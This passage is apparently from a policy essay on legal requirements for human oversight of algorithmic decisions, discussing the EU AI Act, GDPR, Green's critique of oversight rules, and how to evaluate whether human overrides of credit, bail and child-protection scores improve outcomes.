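The AI Act has no equivalent to this analysis. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but Article 26 does not require them to record who overrode an output or to find out whether the override was right.

The bank rule still gives staff an incentive to follow the model, because the required analysis covers only the ratings they changed. It will include a loan officer's bad overrides but not the bad ratings the officer accepted. In the earlier illustration, this would raise the blame for wrongly overriding the model but not for wrongly following it.

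Analysing each person's overrides may also tell the bank very little. Suppose an officer overrides 40 ratings in a year, and that 2% of these borrowers will default if the officer's judgement is sound but 4% if it is poor. The chance that no borrower defaults is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45% with sound judgement, and 0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 20% with poor judgement.

A year without defaults is therefore only weak evidence that the officer is good at this. But a bank can at least keep collecting data, since it eventually learns whether its borrowers repay.

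### Green's case against oversight rules

Some critics think oversight rules can do more harm than good. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies, including laws, bills, guidance documents and material on Allegheny's screening tool. Some of these policies restrict decisions made "solely" by algorithms, as the GDPR does. Others emphasise officials' discretion or require "meaningful" human review, as Washington State does for some uses of facial recognition.

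Green's first premise is that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, which Green says the vast majority of research suggests. The second is that oversight rules make flawed algorithms look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a bad algorithm with a false sense of security. The agency and the software company can then blame a frontline employee for the harm it causes.

The EDPS shares many of the doubts about human ability. It warns that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes, and that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. Langer and colleagues call training, design and organisational conditions "necessary enablers" of effective oversight. Unlike Green, both conclude that oversight can work if organisations provide the right conditions.

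This is plausible, but neither document offers much evidence for it. Many of the EDPS's examples are failures, such as the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Langer and colleagues present a framework and propose ways to evaluate oversight, but report no trial of their own. Even if the conditions are necessary, they may not be enough. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm despite having full authority to override it.

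Green's claim is too sweeping, because Allegheny's screening staff, the suppliers with a slider and a few of those judges all improved on the algorithm in at least some cases. The research is also a limited guide to real workplaces. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, agrees that studies consistently find that oversight does not improve performance, but objects that researchers often generalise from highly stylised experiments and treat all oversight as the same.

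Whether oversight rules excuse bad algorithms depends on what an organisation gains by appointing an overseer. Under both the GDPR and California's rules, a business can avoid some duties by involving a person in the decision, so it has a reason to appoint someone who changes very little, although the SCHUFA judgment makes this harder in the EU. Businesses cannot avoid duties this way under the AI Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Providers must also meet separate requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, so oversight is not the only safeguard.

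The AI Act has an exception for systems that perform only a "preparatory task", and Lauber-Rönsberg lists its meaning as an open question. A company might claim, much as SCHUFA did, that its software only prepares a file for a human decision. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so most of the scores described here don't qualify.

Green's concern about blame is harder to answer. Goldenfein describes oversight rules as a managerial tool for distributing liability. In the Dagstuhl report, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argue that overseers are effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. It follows that well-meaning employees who can't oversee a system effectively are not morally responsible for its errors. That is a good reason not to blame them, but Articles 14 and 26 don't stop an employer from blaming them.

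### Evidence before or after adoption

Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. Under the AI Act's nearest equivalent, public bodies and some private companies must assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe their oversight arrangements and notify a regulator, but they don't have to show that the arrangements work or wait for approval.

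Read strictly, Green's test would bar an agency from using an algorithm unless the agency had evidence that its staff oversee the algorithm well, even if the algorithm improved their decisions. Helping staff override more accurately, or limiting their overrides, might do more good than removing the algorithm.

Langer and colleagues also want organisations to evaluate oversight, but they think it can become effective only through repeated testing and revision. This conflicts with Green's demand for evidence before adoption, because some problems appear only once staff use the system. A small randomised trial, like Larimer County's test of its child-protection score, could satisfy both.

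The AI Act would make it harder to run a trial of oversight. Langer and colleagues suggest comparing a system's performance with and without oversight, but a deployer that removed oversight from a high-risk system in everyday use would probably break the law. The deployer could instead let every overseer override the system but vary how easy that is, as Costello and colleagues did with the lenders' slider.
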